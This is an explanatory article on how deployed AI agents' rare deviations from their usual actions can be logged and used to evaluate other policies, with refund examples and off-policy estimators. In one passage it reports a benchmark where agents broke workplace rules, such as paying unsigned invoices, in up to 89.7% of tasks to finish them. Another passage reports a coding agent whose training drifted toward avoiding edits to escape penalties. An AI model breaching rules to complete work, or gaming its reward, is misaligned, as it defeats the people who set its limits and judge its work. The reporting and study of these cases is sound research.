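# What deployed AI agents learn from their own rare deviations from policy

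## Policies, deviations and the problem of unseen outcomes

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, observes their effects and chooses its next action accordingly. Most agents now in use combine a large language model with a harness (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The model is a neural network that produces text. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that writes its prompts, runs tools for it and keeps records between calls. Such agents answer customers' complaints, edit software and prepare reports. An agent is deployed when it does this work for real users, after its developers have trained and tested it.

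A deployed agent usually does the same thing whenever the same situation comes up. Occasionally it does something else, because the model picks its words partly at random, because its developers built in some random exploration, or because of a mistake. These rare deviations matter for learning because they are the only chance to see what happens after a different action. How much anyone can conclude from them is harder to say, and working that out draws on statistics, decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error.

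### States, actions, rewards and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the agent. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the field notes that researchers often write "state" when they mean "observation". "Situation" is a convenient word for whatever information the agent has when it chooses an action, which is anything it can then do. A reward is a number that measures how well things went, and the agent's objective is to maximize its total reward over time, called the return. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models usually get back only text, such as a description of an outcome or an error message, rather than numbers. Someone therefore has to decide how to turn a customer's reply into a reward.

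An agent's policy is its rule for acting, which gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each situation, while a stochastic policy spreads it out, so the same situation can lead to different actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a language model is inherently a stochastic policy. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program then draws one.

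Tokens are too small a unit for most purposes. It usually doesn't matter to a shop whether its support agent writes "sorry" or "apologies". *AgentRL* (2025), a framework for training agents, treats a complete sequence of tokens as one action and includes both the environment and the text in the model's context in the state. Under this definition, "offer a refund" is a single action, however many words it takes.

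Whether a deviation looks rare depends on which part of an agent's behavior is compared across runs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the same 19 office tasks ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments that the models passed to those tools scored 0.69. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Nearly every reply would therefore count as a deviation if judged by its wording, which would make the term useless, but exceptions in tool choice are rare enough to stand out. Consistency in tool choice was also linked to success. Models completed tasks correctly 90.2% of the time when their tool sequences were highly consistent and 61.2% of the time when they were less consistent,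 while variation in the arguments did not predict success.

An agent's policy depends on its harness as well as its model, so it can change without any retraining. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how often agents broke rules of conduct in banking conversations. Adding a long, harmless memory of the customer raised the violation rate from 9.6% to 11.1%. The effect is small, but the model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so the change in behaviour came from the text that the harness supplied.

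### Rare choices and broken rules

A deviation is an action that the agent's policy or design makes rare in the situation where the agent takes it. If an agent routinely gives refunds for broken goods but almost never for late parcels, only a refund for a late parcel is a deviation. An odd reply to an odd request is not a deviation if the agent would give that reply every time.

In everyday speech, "deviating from policy" instead means breaking a rule that somebody set. An action is often a deviation in one sense but not the other. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent could complete its task only by violating a rule, for instance by paying an invoice that still lacked a signature. The rule was in an internal document, and the harness pressed the agent to finish. Across 12 openly available models, the share of tasks that ended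 in a violation ranged from 1.0% to 89.7%. In 98.3% of the violations, the rule's text had appeared in a tool's output before the agent first used a work tool, so the agents had mostly not overlooked it.

Lee and colleagues ran each task once per model and condition, so 89.7% is the share of tasks in which that model broke the rule and doesn't give the probability that it would do so in any one situation. But if the model had a 1% chance of breaking the rule in every situation, it would have done so in about two of its 194 runs. It did so in about 174, which means that its policy was to break the rule and that it deviated from this policy when it stopped to report the problem.

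In one customer support task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the agent may offer a small goodwill credit, but a larger refund needs finance department approval, which has not been given. Offering the credit might be rare, but it is permitted, while issuing the larger refund would break the rules however often it happened. Software does not always prevent such violations. The simulated refund tool in *trajectory-judge* (2026) checks that the order exists, that it has not already been refunded and that the amount does not exceed the order total, but it does not check whether the customer is eligible. An agent may therefore be able to take a forbidden action, whether rarely or habitually. "Deviation" is best kept for rare actions and "breach" for those that break a rule, because a company might try a rare permitted action more often to learn about it,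 but would be unlikely to do the same with a forbidden one.

### Outcomes nobody sees

An agent sees the outcome of the action it took, but not what would have happened had it chosen differently. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler who plays one machine learns nothing about the others. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2022) illustrates this with film recommendations, where the log records whether the user clicked on the recommended film, but not how they would have responded to any other film.

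Collecting more data under the same policy does not reveal the effects of actions the policy never takes. If an agent always offers store credit, a million conversations will give a precise estimate of how customers respond to store credit but leave the effect of refunds unknown. If the policy is stochastic, the log includes alternatives, but unevenly. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), on learning from such logs, describes them as biased and incomplete, because the actions the old system favoured fill most of the record and feedback on the others is missing. A few deviations provide some data where there was none, which is an important improvement, but the sample is still small.

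During training, developers can get round much of this problem by running the same task again and trying something different, but that is usually impossible in deployment. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) study agents that make one live attempt at each task and receive one piece of feedback before the user moves on. They call the result an exploration bottleneck, meaning that a better attempt may remain untried whether the first was good or bad. To address this, they let the agent make further attempts in isolated copies of the saved workspace while the server is idle. The user never sees these attempts, so the agent scores them itself, using the one piece of real feedback as a guide.

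In their experiments this improved performance both during deployment and on unseen tasks. Two limits matter for deviations. The agent scores the extra attempts by estimating the verdict a user would have given, and Tan and colleagues analyze when errors in those estimates outweigh the gain from trying more. The method also needs a situation that a computer can copy. A computer can copy a folder of spreadsheets but not an annoyed customer, so the agent can only learn how the customer would react to the other offer by actually making it.

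### A support agent and its refunds

In an invented example, a shop's support agent handles one kind of complaint. It offers store credit (action A) in 99% of conversations and a refund (action B) in 1%. The shop permits both, and for now chance alone decides which customers are offered a refund. The reward is 1 if the customer ends the conversation satisfied and 0 if not, and it doesn't include the cost of the refund. Store credit satisfies 60% of customers, and a refund would satisfy 70%. Neither the agent nor the shop knows these two percentages, so they have to be estimated from the record.

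Over 10,000 conversations, the agent will make about 100 refund offers. The number typically varies by chance by ten or so in either direction, and fewer than 80 or more than 120 would be unusual.

Three definitions describe how good these offers are. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ from then on. The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return to expect if it simply follows its policy from the start, which makes it the average of the action values, each weighted by how often the agent picks that action:

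$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The advantage is the difference between the two,

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s).$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) write in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the advantage measures whether an action is better or worse than "the policy's default behavior". Textbooks write the advantage as $A$, but here $A$ already stands for the store credit.

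Each conversation in the example ends with the offer, so the action values equal the satisfaction rates, 0.60 and 0.70. The state value is 0.99 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.601.

| Offer | Probability | Action value | Advantage | Expected number in 10,000 | Expected satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store credit (A) | 0.99 | 0.60 | −0.001 | 9,900 | 5,940 |
| Refund (B) | 0.01 | 0.70 | +0.099 | 100 | 70 |

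Advantages are measured against the policy's own average, so they sum to zero when weighted by the probability of each action. The usual action will therefore nearly always have an advantage close to zero, and any large advantage, positive or negative, will belong to a rare action.

The advantage of a refund also depends on how often the agent offers one. If the agent offered refunds half the time, the state value would rise to 0.65 and the advantage of a refund would fall to 0.05. If it offered only refunds, the advantage would be zero, although each refund would please customers as much as before. An advantage of 0.099 therefore describes one refund from an agent that otherwise behaves as it did. OpenAI's definition includes this condition by assuming that the agent acts according to the old policy "forever after". The condition makes no difference in the one-step example, but it would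 with returning customers, because the value of a refund today would then depend on what the agent offers them next month.

### Three ways to learn from a deviation

Suppose the agent offers a refund and the customer is delighted. The agent can't use that outcome in later sessions unless it is retained somehow. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) describes today's personal agents as largely static between sessions and proposes training them on the day's work while the user is away.

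That proposal changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which the other two routes leave unchanged. At least one company, Cursor, already does this with a product in daily use, its coding agent Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects users' responses to the agent, converts them into rewards and adjusts the weights, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

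A deviation can also change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights, by staying in the context (the text in front of the model during the current task) or in a memory that the harness consults later. If the support agent stores a note after its one happy customer saying that refunds settle this kind of complaint, the note becomes part of later conversations, and the probability of a refund there may be far above 1%. A mistaken note works in the same way. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent acts on a faulty stored rule, stores a record of those actions, and derives the same rule again from the record. Deleting the original rule does not break the loop. The evidence for the loop is only suggestive, because it consists of associations between earlier and later rules. But an agent that kept the raw records and discarded the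 lessons after each task had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) had earlier found that agents did worse when they stored their own flawed runs than when the stored runs were free of error.

Third, someone else may draw the conclusion, whether a developer who reads the logs, a customer or another agent. Cursor's staff noticed that a falling share of Composer's replies contained edits. The reward depended partly on the edits, and the agent could not be penalised for code it didn't write, so training had favoured asking clarifying questions over making risky changes. The staff concluded from this behaviour that training was moving the agent in the wrong direction, and they changed the reward.

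The lesson from the delighted customer depends on the question. One question is what effect the refund had in that conversation. The customer might have been just as happy with store credit, or might have liked something the agent wrote earlier. Another is what would happen if the agent offered a refund every time. That would be a different policy, and a handful of refunds under the present one may be poor evidence about it. A third is how other people and other agents interpret the refund. A customer who hears about it may think it was a mistake, a favour or the shop's new rule, and the next complaint will depend on which of these they believe.

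## Where deviations come from and which ones can serve as experiments

What we can learn from a refund depends on why the agent offered it. In a clinical trial, a random draw decides which patients get the new drug, so the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, including things the doctors never measured. A deviation can likewise serve as an experiment if it meets two conditions. First, we must know its propensity, which is the probability with which the agent chose the action it took. Second, among situations that look the same in the record, the choice must not depend on a confounder, which here means a hidden factor that also affects the outcome.

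Random sampling, deliberate exploration, rounding in the computer's arithmetic and error can all lead to a refund, and the log entry may look the same in every case. But these causes differ greatly in how well they meet the two conditions.

### Sampling at a temperature

At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The serving software, which runs the model for users, turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. If option $i$ has logit $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

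$$P_T(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A low temperature magnifies the gaps between the scores and so favours the leading option. At temperature zero the software always takes the top option, which engineers call greedy decoding. Many systems also use a filter called top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether models' results can be reproduced, used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 for random sampling.

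Suppose the support agent makes its offer by writing a single token, A or B, and the logit of B (the refund) is 4.6 below that of A.

| Setting | Probability of a refund | Expected refunds in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 1% | 100 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.14% | 14 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Any of these with top-p 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, store credit alone has at least 99% of the probability. This passes the filter's 95% threshold, so the filter removes the refund. The refund is then outside the policy's support, the set of actions with a probability above zero, so the agent will never offer one.

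Sampling meets both conditions fairly well. The software can report the probability, and the draw comes from a random number generator that has no connection with the customer. But the probability depends on the prompt. It might be 3% for a refund after an angry complaint and 0.5% after a polite one, and angry customers are probably harder to please. Chance still decides between customers with identical prompts, but customers who get refunds will be angrier on average than those who don't. The software therefore needs to record the probability for each conversation, not just the 1% average.

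Real agents write whole messages, which makes the propensity harder to determine. If the model had a 1% chance of departing from its most likely token at every position, a 500-token reply would contain at least one departure with probability $1-0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. Nearly all of these departures would be changes of wording. The relevant propensity is the probability of offering a refund in any words. In principle, that is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that offer one, but there are far too many to add up.

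Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. By the time such an agent writes "refund", its reasoning has usually settled the choice, so that token may have a probability close to 1 even if only one run in a hundred leads to a refund. One remedy is to make the agent choose the offer with a single token before it writes anything else. Another is to run the same prompt many times and count the refunds, but at a 1% propensity, 1,000 runs would yield only about ten, give or take three, so the estimate would be rough.

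### Exploration by design

In epsilon exploration, code outside the model overrides the model's choice with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and picks an action at random. If there are $K$ actions and the code treats them equally, each has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/K$. With two offers, a refund and store credit, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 means the code randomly picks each one in 1% of conversations.

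Developers can combine this with softmax choice. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, use such a mixture to simulate logs in which different users end up with different language models:

$$p(a \mid x,u)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{z_a(x,u)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(x,u)}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

Here $x$ is the visible context, $u$ is the type of user, which the log does not show, and $z_a$ is the score of option $a$. The first term depends on $u$ and the second does not. If the system records which term produced each choice, an analyst can extract a small, clean experiment from an otherwise confounded log. Without that record, the analyst cannot tell the random choices from the others.

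The random number has to come from code, because language models are bad at producing randomness on request. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a probability of 45%, and it answered "1" in 2 calls out of 100. Setting the temperature to its maximum made essentially no difference. All seven other models they tested also went from almost never answering "1" to almost always answering it as the requested probability passed 50%. When Yang and Zhang asked for code to make the draw, models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 got the proportions right.

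Some later results are better, but unevenly. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT 5.1 split its coin flips 54 to 46 when prompted in Chinese, but its flips were highly skewed in French and Spanish. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to execution rather than knowledge, and finds that even the "random" strings models write for themselves are biased. So a support agent told to offer refunds to one customer in a hundred might offer none, or might offer them at a rate that varies with the customer's language, and in either case the shop would not have a known propensity.

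### Rounding differences

Outputs can vary in practice even under greedy decoding, which should remove all variation. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which one model answered the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of the additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

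The split of 992 to 8 did not come from random draws, although it looks very much like a policy with a 0.8% deviation rate. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, point out that the result is the same every time for a given batch shape. The 0.8% therefore reflects the mix of batch sizes the server happened to run, and it could change with another day's traffic. In one of their tests, batching had no effect on the gap between the top two scores for texts of 512 tokens. For texts of 384 tokens, it changed that gap in batches of 8 and 16 but not in batches of 32.

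These flips are uncommon and mostly confined to close calls. *MarginGate* (2026) reports them in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five models. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's main test, a larger batch changed the top token in 62 of 32,640 steps, and in all 62 the top two options were less than 0.05 logits apart. This effect is far too small to directly produce a refund that trails by 4.6 logits. It could still lead to one indirectly, because one changed word early in a long chain of reasoning can alter everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12.

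It is hard to establish whether rounding flips are independent of the customer. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and customers who write at busy hours may differ from those who write at night. Ambiguous requests also produce more close calls. An operator could eliminate the flips, but *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell 56% when a single request in a batch required exact reproducibility. It suggests that this slowdown may be why most operators eliminate them only for debugging and verification.

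### Errors that pick their customers

An agent may also offer a refund because it misread the complaint, the store-credit tool failed, or the harness has a bug. Nobody knows the probability of such a slip in advance, and slips are more common in some situations than in others. For example, a long, muddled complaint is easier to misread, and its writer may be harder to satisfy whatever the agent offers.

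Suppose the refunds in the example come from misreadings. Half of the requests are hard. The agent mistakenly gives a refund on 1.8% of hard requests and 0.2% of easy ones, so the overall rate is still 1%. Store credit satisfies 80% of easy customers and 40% of hard ones, while a refund satisfies 90% and 50%. As before, 60% of customers would be satisfied if everyone got store credit, and 70% if everyone got a refund.

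| Requests | Store credit offers | Satisfied | Refund offers | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (5,000) | 4,990 | 3,992 (80%) | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Hard (5,000) | 4,910 | 1,964 (40%) | 90 | 45 (50%) |
| All (10,000) | 9,900 | 5,956 (60.2%) | 100 | 54 (54%) |

The satisfaction rate is ten points higher with refunds in each group but about six points lower overall, because 90 of the 100 refunds went to hard requests. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the customers had been chosen at random, about 50 refunds would have gone to each group and about 70 of the 100 customers would have been satisfied. A shop that recorded the difficulty of each request could compare requests of the same difficulty, although it would have only ten easy refunds to go on. Without that record, it would conclude that refunds annoy people, and a million more conversations would only make the wrong figure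 more precise. The overall refund rate wouldn't reveal the problem, since it is 1% whether or not the customers are chosen at random.

Bugs can affect just as narrow a set of cases. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in its coding agent, from spring 2026, that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Once a session had been idle that long, the software deleted the agent's older reasoning at every turn, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. People who leave a session for an hour may well be doing different work from people who don't. The missing reasoning could also spoil the rest of the session, so a bad result after an odd tool choice would not show that the choice itself was bad. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and took over a week to find the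 bug's cause.

Faults in the serving software can also make the propensities wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a compiler fault in top-k selection, a filter that keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. During such a fault, a probability calculated from the official settings may differ from the agent's actual probability of making that choice.

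### What to record, and when

Much of what an analyst needs can be recorded only when the agent chooses an action. The record should contain the full text the model received, including memories and tool outputs, along with the actions available, the action taken and its probability. It should also include the model and harness versions, the sampling settings, and whether the choice came from exploration code or from a fallback after a tool failed. The outcome is added later, and missing outcomes should be recorded too, because customers who never reply may differ from those who do.

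The log must record the probability actually used to sample the action. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, warn that top-p and other processing can make the reported probability differ from the one used in sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, a log that stored the refund's probability before the temperature adjustment would show 1% when the real chance was 0.14%, about seven times too high.

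Calculating the probability afterwards is risky even with the right settings. Developers usually serve a model with one program and train it with another, and the two round differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the probabilities that the two programs computed for the same tokens with the same weights. The average difference was small, but for extreme tokens one probability was about 2.7 times the other (a difference of nearly 1.0 in log probability).

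Rare actions suffer most from this mismatch. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure the disagreement as a shift $d$ in the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If the training program gives a token probability $p$ and the serving program gave it $q$, then

$$\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,e^{d}.$$

They found that the typical size of $d$ hardly depends on how likely the token is. But a shift of a given size changes the ratio more when the token is unlikely. With a shift of 0.5, an action that has a 99% probability under the training program has a ratio of 1.006, a negligible error. An action with a 1% probability has a ratio of 1.64, so its recalculated propensity is 64% too high. Large shifts are more common in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding difference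 can change which subnetworks are used. Yu and colleagues therefore require the value the serving program computed at the moment of sampling.

Saving the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, does not solve the problem. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI lets developers set a seed and gives them a "fingerprint" of its system to help them notice changes, but warns that identical requests may still produce slightly different outputs.

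### Two logs without usable propensities

Ozolcer and Bae (2025) had no recorded propensities for their health-coaching agent in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. Seven students used the agent over several days and rated 280 of its 350 turns. At each turn, the agent chose a tool (web search, code, email or none) and a concise or detailed style. Ozolcer and Bae wanted to know how users would have fared if the agent had always used a tool, or never. They trained a statistical model to predict the agent's choices from features of the conversation and the user, and used the model's predictions as propensities.

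The predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for style. An error of 0.157 may be tolerable for an action the agent takes half the time, but it is far larger than a propensity of 0.01. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that such errors can bias their results. The reconstruction also relies on the features they recorded, so it cannot correct for unrecorded reasons behind a choice. Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304, but its 95% interval (0.001 to 0.524) overlapped with the interval for never using one. With seven users, better propensities would not have settled which was better.

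Jin and Syrgkanis consider logs in which users choose the model themselves. A reader who likes brevity may pick a model known for short summaries and then rate it generously, so the ratings partly reflect who chose the model. They propose combining a small experiment, which assigns models at random, with replay, in which each model answers stored prompts again. The experiment shows how users rate a given output when they didn't choose its source, and replay shows what outputs each model would produce. They prove that, under their assumptions, the two together are enough to determine how well each model would do. The log isn't needed, though it can make the estimates more precise. One assumption is that a hidden trait of the user does not affect the output once the prompt and model are fixed. This generally fails when a conversation goes back and forth, so they restrict the method to single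 exchanges.

They tested the approach on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models. They built the logs and experiments by resampling stored results, so there was no live deployment. They measured how far the recommended model fell short of the best one for each article, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomized records, the experiment alone gave a shortfall of 0.0170, and adding 2,000 log records cut it to 0.0128. With 200 randomized records, the experiment alone reached 0.0121, and the log no longer helped. The log alone also gave 0.0128, so confounding did little harm here, but nobody could have known that from the log.

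## Estimating a different policy from a few deviations

Suppose the shop's log of 10,000 conversations contains correct propensities, and chance alone determined which customers got a refund. The shop wants to know what share of customers would be satisfied if the agent offered everyone a refund. The logging policy is the one that produced the log, and the target policy is the one the shop is considering. Off-policy evaluation means predicting the target policy's results from the log.

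Averaging the outcomes of the 100 refunds works if every customer had the same 1% chance of a refund, but not if the chance varied with the complaint. The standard methods handle both cases by weighting each record.

### Inverse propensity weighting

Let $\pi_0$ be the logging policy, $\pi_1$ the target policy and $q(s,a)$ the average reward of action $a$ in situation $s$. The value of the target policy in that situation is

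$$\sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s)\,q(s,a).$$

The log can't supply this average directly, because its actions came from $\pi_0$. But multiplying and dividing each term by $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\,q(s,a).$$

This is now an average over the logging policy's own actions, in which a ratio multiplies each reward. The ratio is the importance weight, $w$. Averaging the weighted rewards over the $n$ records gives the inverse propensity weighting estimate:

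$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_1(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

The division is only possible if the logging policy's support includes every action that the target policy might take.

If the target policy always offers a refund, each logged refund has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and each store credit offer has a weight of 0. Each refund therefore represents 100 customers. If 70 of the 100 refunds satisfied the customer, the estimated satisfaction rate is 70 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.70.

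Weighting also corrects the misleading comparison from the earlier example, in which 90 of the 100 refunds went to hard requests and only 54 satisfied the customer. Suppose random draws had produced those refunds, with recorded probabilities of 1.8% for hard requests and 0.2% for easy ones. Each refund for a hard request then has a weight of about 56, and each refund for an easy request has a weight of 500. The 45 satisfied customers with hard requests count as 2,500 people, and the 9 with easy requests count as 4,500. The total is 7,000 out of 10,000, which gives the correct satisfaction rate of 70%.

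The estimate has no systematic error, but it is noisy. The number of satisfied refund customers typically varies by about 8.3 around its average of 70, and each one moves the estimate by one percentage point, so the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.083. A 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.86. This includes the 0.60 for store credit, so the shop could not tell whether refunds do better.

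Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2015), in *Toward Minimax Off-policy Value Estimation*, show that the expected squared error is exactly $(V_1+V_2)/n$, where

$$V_1=\sum_a \frac{\pi_1(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}\,\sigma^2(a),\qquad V_2=\sum_a \frac{\pi_1(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}\,q(a)^2-v^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2(a)$ is the variance of the reward for action $a$, and $v$ is the value of the target policy. $V_1$ arises because customers react differently to the same offer. $V_2$ arises because the number of times the agent takes each action varies by chance. In the refund example $V_1$ is 21 and $V_2$ is 48.5, so about 70% of the variance comes from chance variation in the number of refunds, which the shop can count.

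### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

The self-normalised estimate uses that count by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the agent makes 120 refund offers and 84 of them satisfy the customer, plain weighting gives 0.84, while the self-normalised estimate is 0.70. When every refund has the same weight, the self-normalised estimate is just the average outcome of the deviations, with a standard error of 0.046. With an error that size, the shop would detect a ten-point advantage only about six times in ten using a conventional significance test.

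Plain weighting can be badly wrong when software searches for the policy with the highest estimate. Suppose the search finds a policy that repeats the logged offer in each of the 10,000 conversations. Plain weighting estimates its satisfaction rate at 130%, because the store credit offers count for 10,000 customers and the refunds for another 10,000. Self-normalising gives 65%, which is at least possible. Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this problem propensity overfitting and propose the self-normalised estimate as the remedy.

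The doubly robust estimate adds a model that predicts the reward, $\hat q(s,a)$. It starts with the model's prediction for the target policy and uses the weighted records only to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi_1(a \mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

If the model predicts that refunds satisfy 65% of customers, the 70 observed successes exceed the prediction by 5. The correction is 5 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.05, and adding it to 0.65 again gives an estimate of 0.70. Plain weighting is the special case in which the model always predicts zero, so its corrections are large and noisy. Statisticians already used the technique widely when *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to policies. The technique has no systematic error if either the propensities or the reward model is correct. In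 practice neither is exactly right, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) analyzes how errors in each affect the result.

A faulty log affects the methods very differently. The table assumes 100 refunds with 70 satisfied customers, except in the last column, where the agent made no refunds.

| Method | Standard error | Estimate if the log wrongly gives a propensity of 2% | Estimate if the agent never offers refunds |
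|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.083 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Self-normalised | 0.046 | 0.70 | undefined (0/0) |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 0.65 | 0.046 | 0.675 | 0.65 |

Self-normalising cancels an error that multiplies every weight by the same factor. It would not help if the logged propensities were too high for angry customers and too low for polite ones.

### What no estimator can beat

A more sophisticated estimator won't be much more accurate than a simple average of the 100 refunds. Li and colleagues study the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee. As the log grows, the minimax squared error approaches $V_1/n$. In the refund example, this corresponds to a standard error of 0.046, which averaging the deviations achieves.

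They also find that ignoring the true propensities can give better estimates. Their regression estimator averages the outcomes of each action, then weights each average by how often the target policy would take that action. This is the same as plain weighting with each action's observed frequency in place of its propensity, for instance 1.2% when the agent made 120 refund offers. The regression estimator reaches the minimax limit in large samples, while plain weighting generally does not. In small samples with many actions, it can do much worse than the best possible estimator.

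The limit itself depends on the propensity. For a target policy that always offers refunds, the variance grows in proportion to one over the propensity:

| Propensity of a refund | Expected refunds in 10,000 | Standard error, plain weighting | Standard error, average of refunds | Conversations needed for a standard error of 0.01, using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 21,000 |
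| 1% | 100 | 0.083 | 0.046 | 210,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 2.1 million |

A standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,100 refunds at any propensity, because the variance of a single outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and 0.21/2,100 = 0.01². The propensity determines how long the shop waits for those refunds. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that choosing propensities with the later evaluation in mind can give the same accuracy with fewer observations.

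Deviations can be too rare to be worth using. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) establishes the minimax error, which is the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve, up to a constant factor for logs of any size, when rewards are bounded and the propensities known. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target policy always takes an action that the logging policy takes with probability $p$, the minimax squared error from $n$ logged decisions is of the order of $1/(np)$ or 1, whichever is smaller. Since $np$ is the expected number of deviations, if the shop expects only one refund in its log, no estimator can guarantee much more accuracy than a guess.

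When there are many actions, an estimator can use the data on those the logging policy often took and ignore the rest. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, the target policy chose uniformly among many actions, a few of which the logging policy almost never took. As the log and the number of actions grew together, the squared error of plain weighting fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while that of an estimator that stopped weighting the rarest actions fell in proportion to $1/n$. Ignoring an action biases the estimate, but only slightly if the target policy seldom takes that action. This doesn't help the shop, because its target policy always takes the action that would be ignored.

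### Effective sample size

The usual warning sign of an unreliable weighted estimate is a low effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that the effective sample size ranges from 1, when a single record has all the weight, to the total number of records, when all the weights are equal. The variance of the weighted estimate is roughly that of a plain average over this effective number of records. In the basic refund example, the effective sample size is 100 out of 10,000 records. In the version where hard requests were more likely to get refunds, it is only 36, because the ten refunds for easy requests have half of the total weight.

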